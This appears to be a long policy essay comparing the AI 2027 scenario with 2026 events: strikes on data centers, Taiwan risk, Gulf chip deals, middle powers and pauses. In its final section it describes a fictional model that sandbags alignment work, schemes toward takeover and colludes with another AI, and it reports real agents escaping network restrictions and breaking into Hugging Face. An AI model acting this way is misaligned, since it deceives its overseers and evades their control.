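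Chips concentrated at one secure site are easier to protect from hackers but more vulnerable to bombing than chips spread across many sites, so a government's choice may depend on which attack it fears more. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would try hacking before bombing, so a country with strong defenses against hacking could make bombing more likely.

A successful strike on a data center would destroy chips, but the model would survive if a copy of its weights existed elsewhere. Losing chips would hurt China more than the US, because China makes fewer and can't freely buy more.

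### Attacks in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. Amazon wouldn't comment on that claim but confirmed the attacks and the damage.

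Amazon divides each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had outages. The zones in a region are no more than 100 kilometers apart, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). That distance protects against a fire or a power cut, but not a coordinated drone attack.

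The damage turned out to be worse than it first appeared. Two days after the attack, Amazon said its repairs in the Emirates were making progress. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. In September Amazon admitted it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved, often using backups.

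Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers in the autumn. Russia struck several in Kyiv in September, claiming that Ukraine's army used them to communicate and process intelligence. A ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at another site on October 19, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). CNews, a Russian technology site, reported a drone strike on a data center in Dnipro on December 2. Russia's defense ministry said the center handled satellite images for the Ukrainian army, but didn't say how badly the drones had damaged it.

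In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attacks as retaliation for the Russian strikes. One of the sites, in the Kaluga region, was designed to use 63 megawatts. The company that made the drones says the site is Yandex's largest data center and that the attack disabled several of its modules, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

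The Yandex attack is the closest of these to the strikes in *AI 2027*, because the three sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips. Russia will have trouble replacing the chips under Western sanctions, although Mint's *Decoded* describes the long-term effect on Russian AI as uncertain. Ukraine later struck a data center that Russia's largest bank was building.

Data centers are easy to find and can't move. Their guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders, not drones. Attackers can shut down a data center without damaging its servers by cutting off its power or cooling. Operators can put screens around generators and cooling units, or use radar and cameras to spot drones early. Shooting down or jamming drones usually requires official permission, and some new drones don't use radio control, according to Stokel-Walker's article for *Scientific American*.

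Spreading the work across countries has helped more. When a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost in September, only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An AI company would find this harder to copy, because a website needs little computing power and can run almost anywhere, while a company that uses all its chips for research has no spare cluster for a large training run.

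The attacks of 2026 show that cheap drones can disable a commercial data center, and that governments at war will use them to do it. Ukraine hit AI hardware in a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, and their targets were within reach of their drones. The United States and China would have to start a war with each other to do the same. The sites in *AI 2027* are also much larger. The Tianwan zone, estimated earlier at almost 5 gigawatts, would use nearly 80 times as much power as the Kaluga data center and would presumably be far better defended.

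### Why *AI 2027* leaves out an invasion of Taiwan

Beijing twice considers acting against Taiwan in the story. In mid-2026 some Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. In August 2027, with China two months behind, hawks argue for action because TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips. The story doesn't explain why China's leaders hold back.

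The way the scenario was written may be part of the explanation. Its writers repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next, and this method would leave out an invasion because one is unlikely in any given year, even if the risk is serious. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold, a prediction market whose users gave an invasion about a 22 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The post's author, who isn't a China specialist, thought the first figure a little high.

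An invasion would also come too late to help China in the story. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 40 million H100-equivalents to 100 million during 2027. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would reach about 74 million by the end of August. If TSMC stopped production then, the world would end the year with at most about a quarter less compute than forecast. OpenBrain would keep the chips it had, and it would be about four months from superintelligence at that point.

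If AI takes longer, losing TSMC matters much more, so the blog post argues that forecasters who expect superintelligence in the 2030s should say how they treat a war over Taiwan. It mentions another scenario in which China blockades the island only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project returned to a 2027 date, which makes the omission easier to defend, at least for readers who accept the new date.

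### What losing TSMC would do to each side

A war would probably stop most chip production in Taiwan, whoever won it. Either side might destroy the factories. Even if they survived, China would have trouble running them without their engineers, some of whose knowledge isn't written down. Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The blog post cites one report in which other companies need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that world processor output would be at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

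The United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips. It would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China's own factories might keep running, but companies there would lose the Nvidia chips that they now buy, smuggle or rent, and they couldn't expect much foreign memory for their own chips.

The chips already installed would then matter most, and American companies own far more of them. If they own 70 percent of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, they have 28 million, compared with just under 3 million in China by Epoch AI's figures. Huawei is on course to make about 0.9 million a year. Even if its output rose tenfold and the United States added nothing, China would need almost three years to catch up. The loss of TSMC would therefore slow both countries but leave the United States ahead for some time. China would gain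 more from the loss if the contest lasted into the 2030s, when its own factories might have improved.

Beijing might also get access to Taiwan's chips without destroying the factories. It could blockade the island or seize some of its outlying islands, then offer to stop in exchange for weaker export controls. According to the blog post, an American government that didn't take AGI seriously might accept such a deal without realizing how much it was giving up.

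### Scenarios that include a war

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, written in response to *AI 2027*, keeps most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war causes a depression, which cuts AI companies' spending. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep China from capturing it. The US and China rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years. In early 2027, DeepCent has a model slightly better than its best researcher, but it lacks the chips to improve the model much. By the end of the year progress is becoming very slow, and there is no superhuman AI this decade.

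Its author called this scenario only semi-plausible, and the early steps didn't happen. Spending on AI data centers rose faster than *AI 2027* expected, and China hadn't invaded Taiwan by early December 2026. The scenario is more useful for showing how much *AI 2027* depends on a steady supply of Taiwanese chips. Another post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, imagines a Chinese victory over Taiwan and economic warfare that bursts the American AI bubble, after which China's AI industry becomes the world's best by 2030 or sooner. China would need to keep its AI industry growing through the war, which would be difficult given its dependence on foreign chips.

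Specialists take the risk of war seriously but disagree about when it might start. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 but had not necessarily decided to do so. China has since built special barges for landing troops and practiced using civilian ferries to carry military vehicles. At the end of December 2025 it held live-fire exercises around the island that rehearsed a blockade of major ports. Frequent exercises make a real blockade harder to recognize in its first hours.

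None of these preparations requires a belief in AGI. China has wanted control of Taiwan for far longer than it has worried about AI chips, so it could start a war for reasons that *AI 2027* doesn't consider. Leaders might then come to see AGI as a weapon during the war. In that case, the blog post predicts attacks on chip factories and data centers, and little time for safety research or cooperation. It adds that the two countries could delay AGI significantly if they did enough damage to each other's projects.

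## The Gulf states, Europe and other middle powers

In *AI 2027*, Taiwan makes most of America's AI chips, but its government has no role in the story, and few other governments have one. The Americans keep their allies uninformed until a press leak in October 2027, Russia fails to steal OpenBrain's model, and Europe's calls for a pause have no effect. In reality, *middle powers* (countries that are unlikely to build AGI first but have something the leaders need) bargained over chips, data centers and chipmaking machines in 2025 and 2026.

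### Why two players can seem enough

The omission follows from the compute forecast behind the story. Dean expects countries other than the United States and China to own 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, down from 9 percent three years earlier. They use more than they own because they rent from American cloud companies, but he expects their share of use to fall too, from 18 to 11 percent. He still expects the compute they own to grow more than sixfold, to about 5 million H100-equivalents. If these countries pooled all of it, they would have a quarter of OpenBrain's compute.

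A small project would fall further behind every month once AI was speeding up AI research. So a forecaster can leave everyone else out if only the largest projects matter and superintelligence follows within a year. According to a May 2026 draft of a rival forecast, the AI Futures Project later estimated that the United States and China had about 98 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026, and expected them to have practically all of it by the end of the decade.

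Countries other than the US and China can affect the race without AGI projects of their own, by hosting the leaders' data centers or making equipment the leaders can't replace, though there is good reason to ignore them as competitors. They will have more time to use that position if AGI comes in the 2030s.

### What the Gulf deals have produced

Before 2025, Washington blocked large exports of AI chips to the Gulf states for fear that the chips would end up in China, according to Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. The Trump administration reversed this policy in May 2025, when it announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the UAE deal included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

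Much less has been licensed or built.

| | Announced | Chips licensed | Running in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 gigawatts | Up to 35,000 in 2025 | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year, progress unclear |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | 3 gigawatts by 2030, over 6 by 2034 | Up to 35,000 in 2025 | Nvidia and AMD systems for government and business customers |
| Qatar | Data centers for the licensed chips | 300,000 in November 2026 | Too soon after the approval |

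The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In June officials promised 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), published in late October, puts the likely figure at only 200 megawatts and says that everything after the first gigawatt exists only on paper.

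The licenses also look small compared with the plans. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on just over 200 megawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would fill about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, and the rest of the chips would need other approvals, such as licenses for American companies. Even at 500,000 chips a year, filling the whole campus would take five years.

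Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the company behind most of the kingdom's AI plans. By September 2026 Humain had an AMD system and a separate cloud service running on Nvidia chips, and Adobe had agreed to move some work onto a third system, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). In October Humain expanded its Nvidia order to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. Most of the chips won't arrive until mid-2027, and the order is only 5 percent of the 1.7 gigawatts Humain says it will have that year.

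Companies want to build in the Gulf mainly because building there is fast. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. A year's delay costs an American project about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A typical large project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE therefore ranked first and Germany last.

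That ranking leaves out the war with Iran. In the paper's long-war scenario, which assumes a year's delay and higher insurance and building costs, the UAE drops to sixth. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was already reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites, some underground. But each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

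### Hosting chips and controlling them

Gulf governments don't necessarily control the chips in their countries. For example, Humain is developing a planned AI campus at Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, with DataVolt, a digital infrastructure company that will own and operate the site. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), and it will presumably rent that capacity to its own customers. Fifty of the 84 megawatts in Humain's Nvidia order are for an unnamed American client.

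Leading AI companies also depend on other companies' hardware at home. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. An AI company can operate this way as long as it can rely on the courts and the government to enforce its contracts. Abroad, the host government controls the land, the electricity and the police, so it could shut down a data center or seize the chips.

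If a host country seized chips, they would lose value quickly. Washington could cut off replacements, and if the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.25-fold a year, the seized chips' share of it would fall to a fifth of its original level in two years. So a host country has more power to interrupt someone else's work than to start a competitive project of its own.

The United States has set its terms for this arrangement through licenses and rules. Up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips for Qatar will go to data centers owned by American companies, and the rest will go to QAI, a state-owned company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips going to the UAE unless every party to the deal is on a preapproved list. Chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also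 require licenses, with an exception for some American users.

The same rule restricts any data center, in any country, that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of raw computing power. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction can apply years after a sale, because a foreign data center needs American permission to start serving such customers with chips it already owns. Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers and treat a refusal to share that information as a warning sign.

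On paper, the United States has some authority over chips that a foreign company has already bought and installed. Enforcing this abroad will be harder, because a customer can hide behind a shell company and American inspectors need the host country's cooperation to look inside a building.

### Two opposite American fears

Some Americans worry that the United States will lose control over its compute because of the Gulf deals. Egan warns that undemocratic countries with money, energy and few permitting rules could build data centers large enough to rival America's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the countries that host data centers will shape who controls AI and what values it has, so they want most data centers to be in democracies.

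The announced plans are too small for the Gulf to overtake the United States soon. Once finished, the Abu Dhabi campus would use a tenth of the power that Dean expects American AI data centers to need at the end of 2027, and it won't be finished by then. Security is a more immediate problem, because a data center has to hold a copy of a model's weights to run it, and each foreign site is another place where they could be stolen. The Trump administration had never enforced a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, and the November rule formally ended it.

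Egan supports the Gulf partnerships because she also worries that partners might turn to China if Washington refuses. China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund alone. As a compromise, she proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while selling other partners less powerful systems under security conditions.

That division may not hold if AI starts doing AI research. Running AI researchers takes only a small share of OpenBrain's compute in Dean's forecast, so a data center that a company built abroad to answer customers' questions could run them too.

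China's limited chip output weakens the argument that rejecting partners would push them toward China. The full Abu Dhabi campus would need about 2.5 million Nvidia chips of the kind in Abilene, or roughly 6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei is on course to make less than 1 million in 2026, and at that rate its entire output for about seven years would have to go to the UAE. A rejected partner could still use Chinese models, which need far fewer chips to run than to train, and China might have more hardware to offer in the 2030s.

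The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He had an incentive to say this to an American audience while the UAE was waiting for more chips. But the UAE probably also had no alternative, since no other supplier was of comparable size.

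### Suppliers that the leaders depend on

A few American allies are in a stronger position than the Gulf states because they make things that money can't quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which factories need to make the most advanced chips. Chipmakers use ASML's machines, including older models, to make about 90 percent of all semiconductors, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025) from EUISS, the European Union's security think tank. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making AI processors. South Korea's SK Hynix has about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung, also Korean, makes too. Japanese companies supply other chipmaking machines and the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires.

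So far these countries have mostly used their position against China, at the US government's urging, and haven't used it to demand anything comparable from the United States. The Dutch government, for example, has refused to license exports of EUV lithography machines to China since 2019, which is one reason Chinese chips lag behind.

If Taiwan or South Korea stopped delivering chips, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, much as they would in a war over Taiwan. An embargo on ASML's chipmaking machines would work more slowly, since factories would keep the machines they had. It would matter more after 2027, when Dean expects processor production, which depends on those machines, to become a tighter limit on AI chips.

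A threat by Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands to stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment isn't very believable. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and the best machines from the Dutch company ASML contain American parts, including the light source. Stopping supplies would also help China, which already gets little of this equipment and whose own factories would keep running. These governments are more likely to get something by asking for a specific favor, such as early access to a new model, than by threatening to stop the whole industry.

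### *Europe 2031*: a scenario with a third region

*Europe 2031* (2026) describes the AI race from the perspective of Europe, which supplies the race but doesn't lead it. A group of AI researchers, policy specialists and investors published it in June 2026. They borrowed the format of *AI 2027* but aren't affiliated with it. The story follows two fictional characters, a European Commission official and a start-up founder in Silicon Valley. The group doesn't call it a prediction and says openly that it wants to push Europe to act.

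In Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), an open model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027. The United States and China respond by banning open frontier models, so Europe becomes more dependent on closed American ones. In 2028 Washington makes the Dutch stop selling ASML's older machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return. In 2029, with compute scarce, the United States rations access to its best AI by country. Most of Europe ends up in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. By 2031 Washington wants control of ASML and issues an ultimatum.

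The two superpowers are still racing in 2031, more than three years after the date *AI 2027* gives for superintelligence. Europe never becomes a serious competitor, and the longer race gives the United States time to use its lead against its allies as well as against China. There are precedents for this. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule capped compute exports to most of the world, and since June 2026 the American government has helped choose which partners get the best models early.

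The scenario's own compute forecast draws on Dean's but has slower growth. In it, the world's AI data center capacity rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, as annual growth slows from around 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

| Share of world AI compute, by power use | 2026 | 2031, main story | 2031, if Europe changes course |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 80% | Just under 70% | About 60% |
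| China | About 11% | About 15% | About 13.5% |
| Europe | About 5% | Just over 5% | 15% |
| Everyone else | About 4% | About 11% | Slightly below 11% |

China's current share is about twice what it would be in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power.

In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Europe's capacity grows tenfold in five years, to 21 gigawatts, but its share hardly changes. The gap with the United States widens from about 16 gigawatts to more than 200. Even that growth depends on Europe building most of what companies and governments have announced.

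The forecast for everyone else is shakier. The paper lists announced projects worth almost 24 gigawatts in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. That is only about 6 percent of the 2031 total, so smaller or still unannounced projects would have to supply another 17 gigawatts to reach 11 percent. The Gulf's record so far is a reason to expect less capacity than has been announced. But for the AI Futures Project's figure of practically zero to be right, nearly all of these projects would have to fail.

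### What middle powers could change

Middle powers can most easily change where new data centers go, because speed matters so much to the companies building them. OpenAI received its first chips in Abilene in June 2025, and the site had 100,000 by December. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories", but a year later nobody had started building one. Faster permits and grid connections would help Europe, but they wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Chip factories already sell nearly all they can make, so more chips for Europe means fewer for the United States, the Gulf or someone else. Middle powers are therefore competing with each other as well as with the leaders.

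Hosting data centers is useful to middle powers mainly as something to trade for access to AI models. *Europe 2031* recommends letting American companies build in Europe if the data centers stay under European law and Europeans get guaranteed use of the best models. A written guarantee would protect access better than hosting alone, since an American company that owns the chips can otherwise decide who uses them. But the US government could still overrule the company, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

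A group of countries would be harder to pressure than the Netherlands alone. *Europe 2031* proposes a small coalition of the Netherlands, Germany and France with Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want a coalition of democracies, but theirs includes the United States and aims to beat authoritarian rivals. A country could join both, though a member of an American-led bloc would struggle to present itself to Beijing as neutral.

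*Europe 2031* suggests that mediating between the United States and China could be the coalition's most important job. For that, it would need something to offer each side. The coalition has plenty that Washington wants, but after years of export controls it has little left to withhold from China apart from older machines, spare parts and repairs. If the Dutch gave those up without getting anything in return, as they do in the scenario, Europe would lose most of its remaining influence over Beijing.

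The coalition might be more useful for checking an agreement than for forcing one. Its members build or equip the factories that make nearly all advanced chips, so their sales records could help inspectors work out how many chips each side should have. The records would miss some smuggled chips and much of Huawei's production, and the members would have to agree in advance to share them. In *AI 2027*, foreign leaders start holding summits only after the leak in October 2027, about two months before superintelligence.

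## Whether competition prevents a slowdown

In *AI 2027*, foreign leaders call for a pause in October 2027, and a joint committee that the US government has just set up with OpenBrain decides what to do. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome would change if two of the ten members switched their votes.

### The evidence against Agent-4

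OpenBrain's safety researchers have several reasons to suspect Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The researchers have also built deliberately deceptive models and found that OpenBrain's methods don't reliably detect or remove the deception.

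This evidence is inconclusive because the monitoring tools often raise false alarms and the experiments with deceptive models show only that Agent-4 could be hiding something.

The researchers want to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor, even if that model is less capable. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with some extra safety training and closer monitoring. AI 2027 adds that the people deciding would lose a lot of power if they slowed down, so they have a personal reason to continue as well as the public-spirited one of competing with China.

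### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could soon overthrow his government, and his experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favor negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

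In October the argument for continuing was that the lead was too small to give up, but a month later it is that the lead is growing. This fits poorly with the views of Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who expect a wide lead to allow more caution, because the president in the story treats a better position as another reason to continue. However, the lead is still only three months, and he might act differently if it were two years.

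In 2028 Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Each government gives its AI control of weapons and factories to beat the other. In 2029 they agree to a treaty, proposed by the AIs, that ends the buildup and replaces both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

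### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them contradicting each other. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

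The president regains the lead by merging American projects. He uses the Defense Production Act, as the White House had planned in August, to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this because they get a place in the merged project. By February 2028, OpenBrain's research progress multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

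Kokotajlo and colleagues credit this lead to compute, but sabotage may matter as much. American attacks slow China's progress by 40 percent that month. If DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes that loss, it would have been 250 without the attacks, making DeepCent the faster of the two.

The slowdown is also brief. By January OpenBrain has an aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and it starts racing again. In February its AI gives the president three options: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April some of the safety researchers beg for more time to check the first superintelligent model, Safer-4, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

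China is under the same pressure. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks an alignment method that it expects to be quick, and the method fails. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public treaty whose enforcement system also enforces their private deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but Beijing knows only about the public version. Two years later China's AI helps bring down the Communist Party.

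In this ending, humans, or at least a few Americans, keep control, but the bargain with China is really made with China's AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice at the branch point, but they don't recommend the rest of the ending and consider its alignment assumptions optimistic.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a company has a three-month lead, meaning its rival needs three months to reach the company's present level. If the company stops for two months and the rival keeps its pace, one month of the lead is left. If the rival also gains a month through theft or faster research, the lead is gone.

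| During the two months | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| The leader stops and the rival keeps its pace | 1 month |
| The rival also gains a month through theft or catch-up | None |
| The leader works at half speed instead of stopping | 2 months |
| The rival slows to half speed because it was copying the leader | 2 months |
| Both stop | 3 months |
| The leader stops, but another company was only 1 month behind | The other company leads by 1 month |

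The fourth row may be realistic for China as long as its companies train on American models' answers, because they would have less to copy if American companies paused. But a pause would help a thief who needs months to copy a large model file, because the model wouldn't be out of date by the time the copying finished.

In the last row the threat comes from a competitor at home, and merging the companies, as in the slowdown ending, would remove it.

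The example also doesn't show what happens after a lead is lost. If AI research compounds quickly, a rival that gets ahead might stay ahead permanently. OpenBrain recovers because it can add a lot of compute. A country with several times its rival's compute can therefore pause for longer than its lead in months suggests, if it can combine that compute in time.

The fifth row requires an agreement that each side can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the easiest one to verify would have both countries switch off their AI chips and admit inspectors. Each would expect the other to hide a few clusters, but a cluster with 5 percent of a country's former compute would do research only about 5 percent as fast. A rival three months behind would then need five years to catch up with a leader that had really stopped. Smuggled chips could shorten that time considerably, and both countries would have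 to leave very expensive chips idle.

A less disruptive method would use tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report what the chips were running and let permitted work continue. By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, both governments have been developing such methods but still have no agreement, because neither wants to seem to give in and neither fully trusts the technology.

### Pauses and appeals in 2026

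Anthropic adopted a version of this reasoning in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Those competitors include American companies, so the change isn't only about competition with China.

The day after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended in September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

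Yet companies did stop some work that summer and autumn. The details below come from posts by OpenAI and Anthropic and reporting by Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training its latest models for deployment by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behavior) | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of this kind of training | Until August 28 |
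| Anthropic | Hacking tests on outside systems and some riskier training | Several weeks, for the training |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced with the decision |

The August pauses did little to set the companies back. Two weeks is 6 to 8 percent of the six to eight months that probably separated released American and Chinese models at the time. OpenAI began giving customers GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic released a new model the day after it described its own pauses. Close competition didn't stop the two companies from taking short breaks, since both paused even though neither could count on a lead of months over the other.

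OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a major release it had planned for the following month. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This is the closest parallel to Agent-4, because a company acted on warning signs from its own tests. However, OpenBrain's committee has to decide whether to keep using a model inside the company. Holding back a product doesn't slow research if the company's researchers can still use the model.

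OpenAI's pause in late September affected internal work and had no fixed end date. It is the best evidence that a leading company will slow its own research, though its strength as evidence depends on how long the pause lasted. OpenAI paused because an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenBrain's committee has less clear evidence against Agent-4, only indirect signs of deception. OpenBrain would also lose the equivalent of years of ordinary research for each month of delay, which was not true of any company in 2026.

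Industry leaders also publicly asked for a slower pace, in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and in Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Of the three, Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

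This is roughly what one would expect from companies that fear falling behind. Letting evaluators in takes little time, so a company can do it alone, while steps that would delay it depend on what its rivals do. Still, OpenBrain's leaders never ask for a coordinated slowdown, even though a government can work more easily with a company that wants its rivals to slow down with it than with one that wants to win.

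### The US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, United Daily News reports. After Xi's visit later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

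*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements of the talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Two days later a ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

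Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi discussed AI later that month and agreed on human control of military decisions. The formal dialogue was scheduled for November 27. United Daily News reported beforehand that both sides had confirmed the date, but that report doesn't show whether the meeting took place.

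The incident channel could be useful even if the talks achieve nothing else. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other side that an AI agent had entered that side's infrastructure by accident. But the two governments have to agree on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests reporting any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report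 serious incidents.

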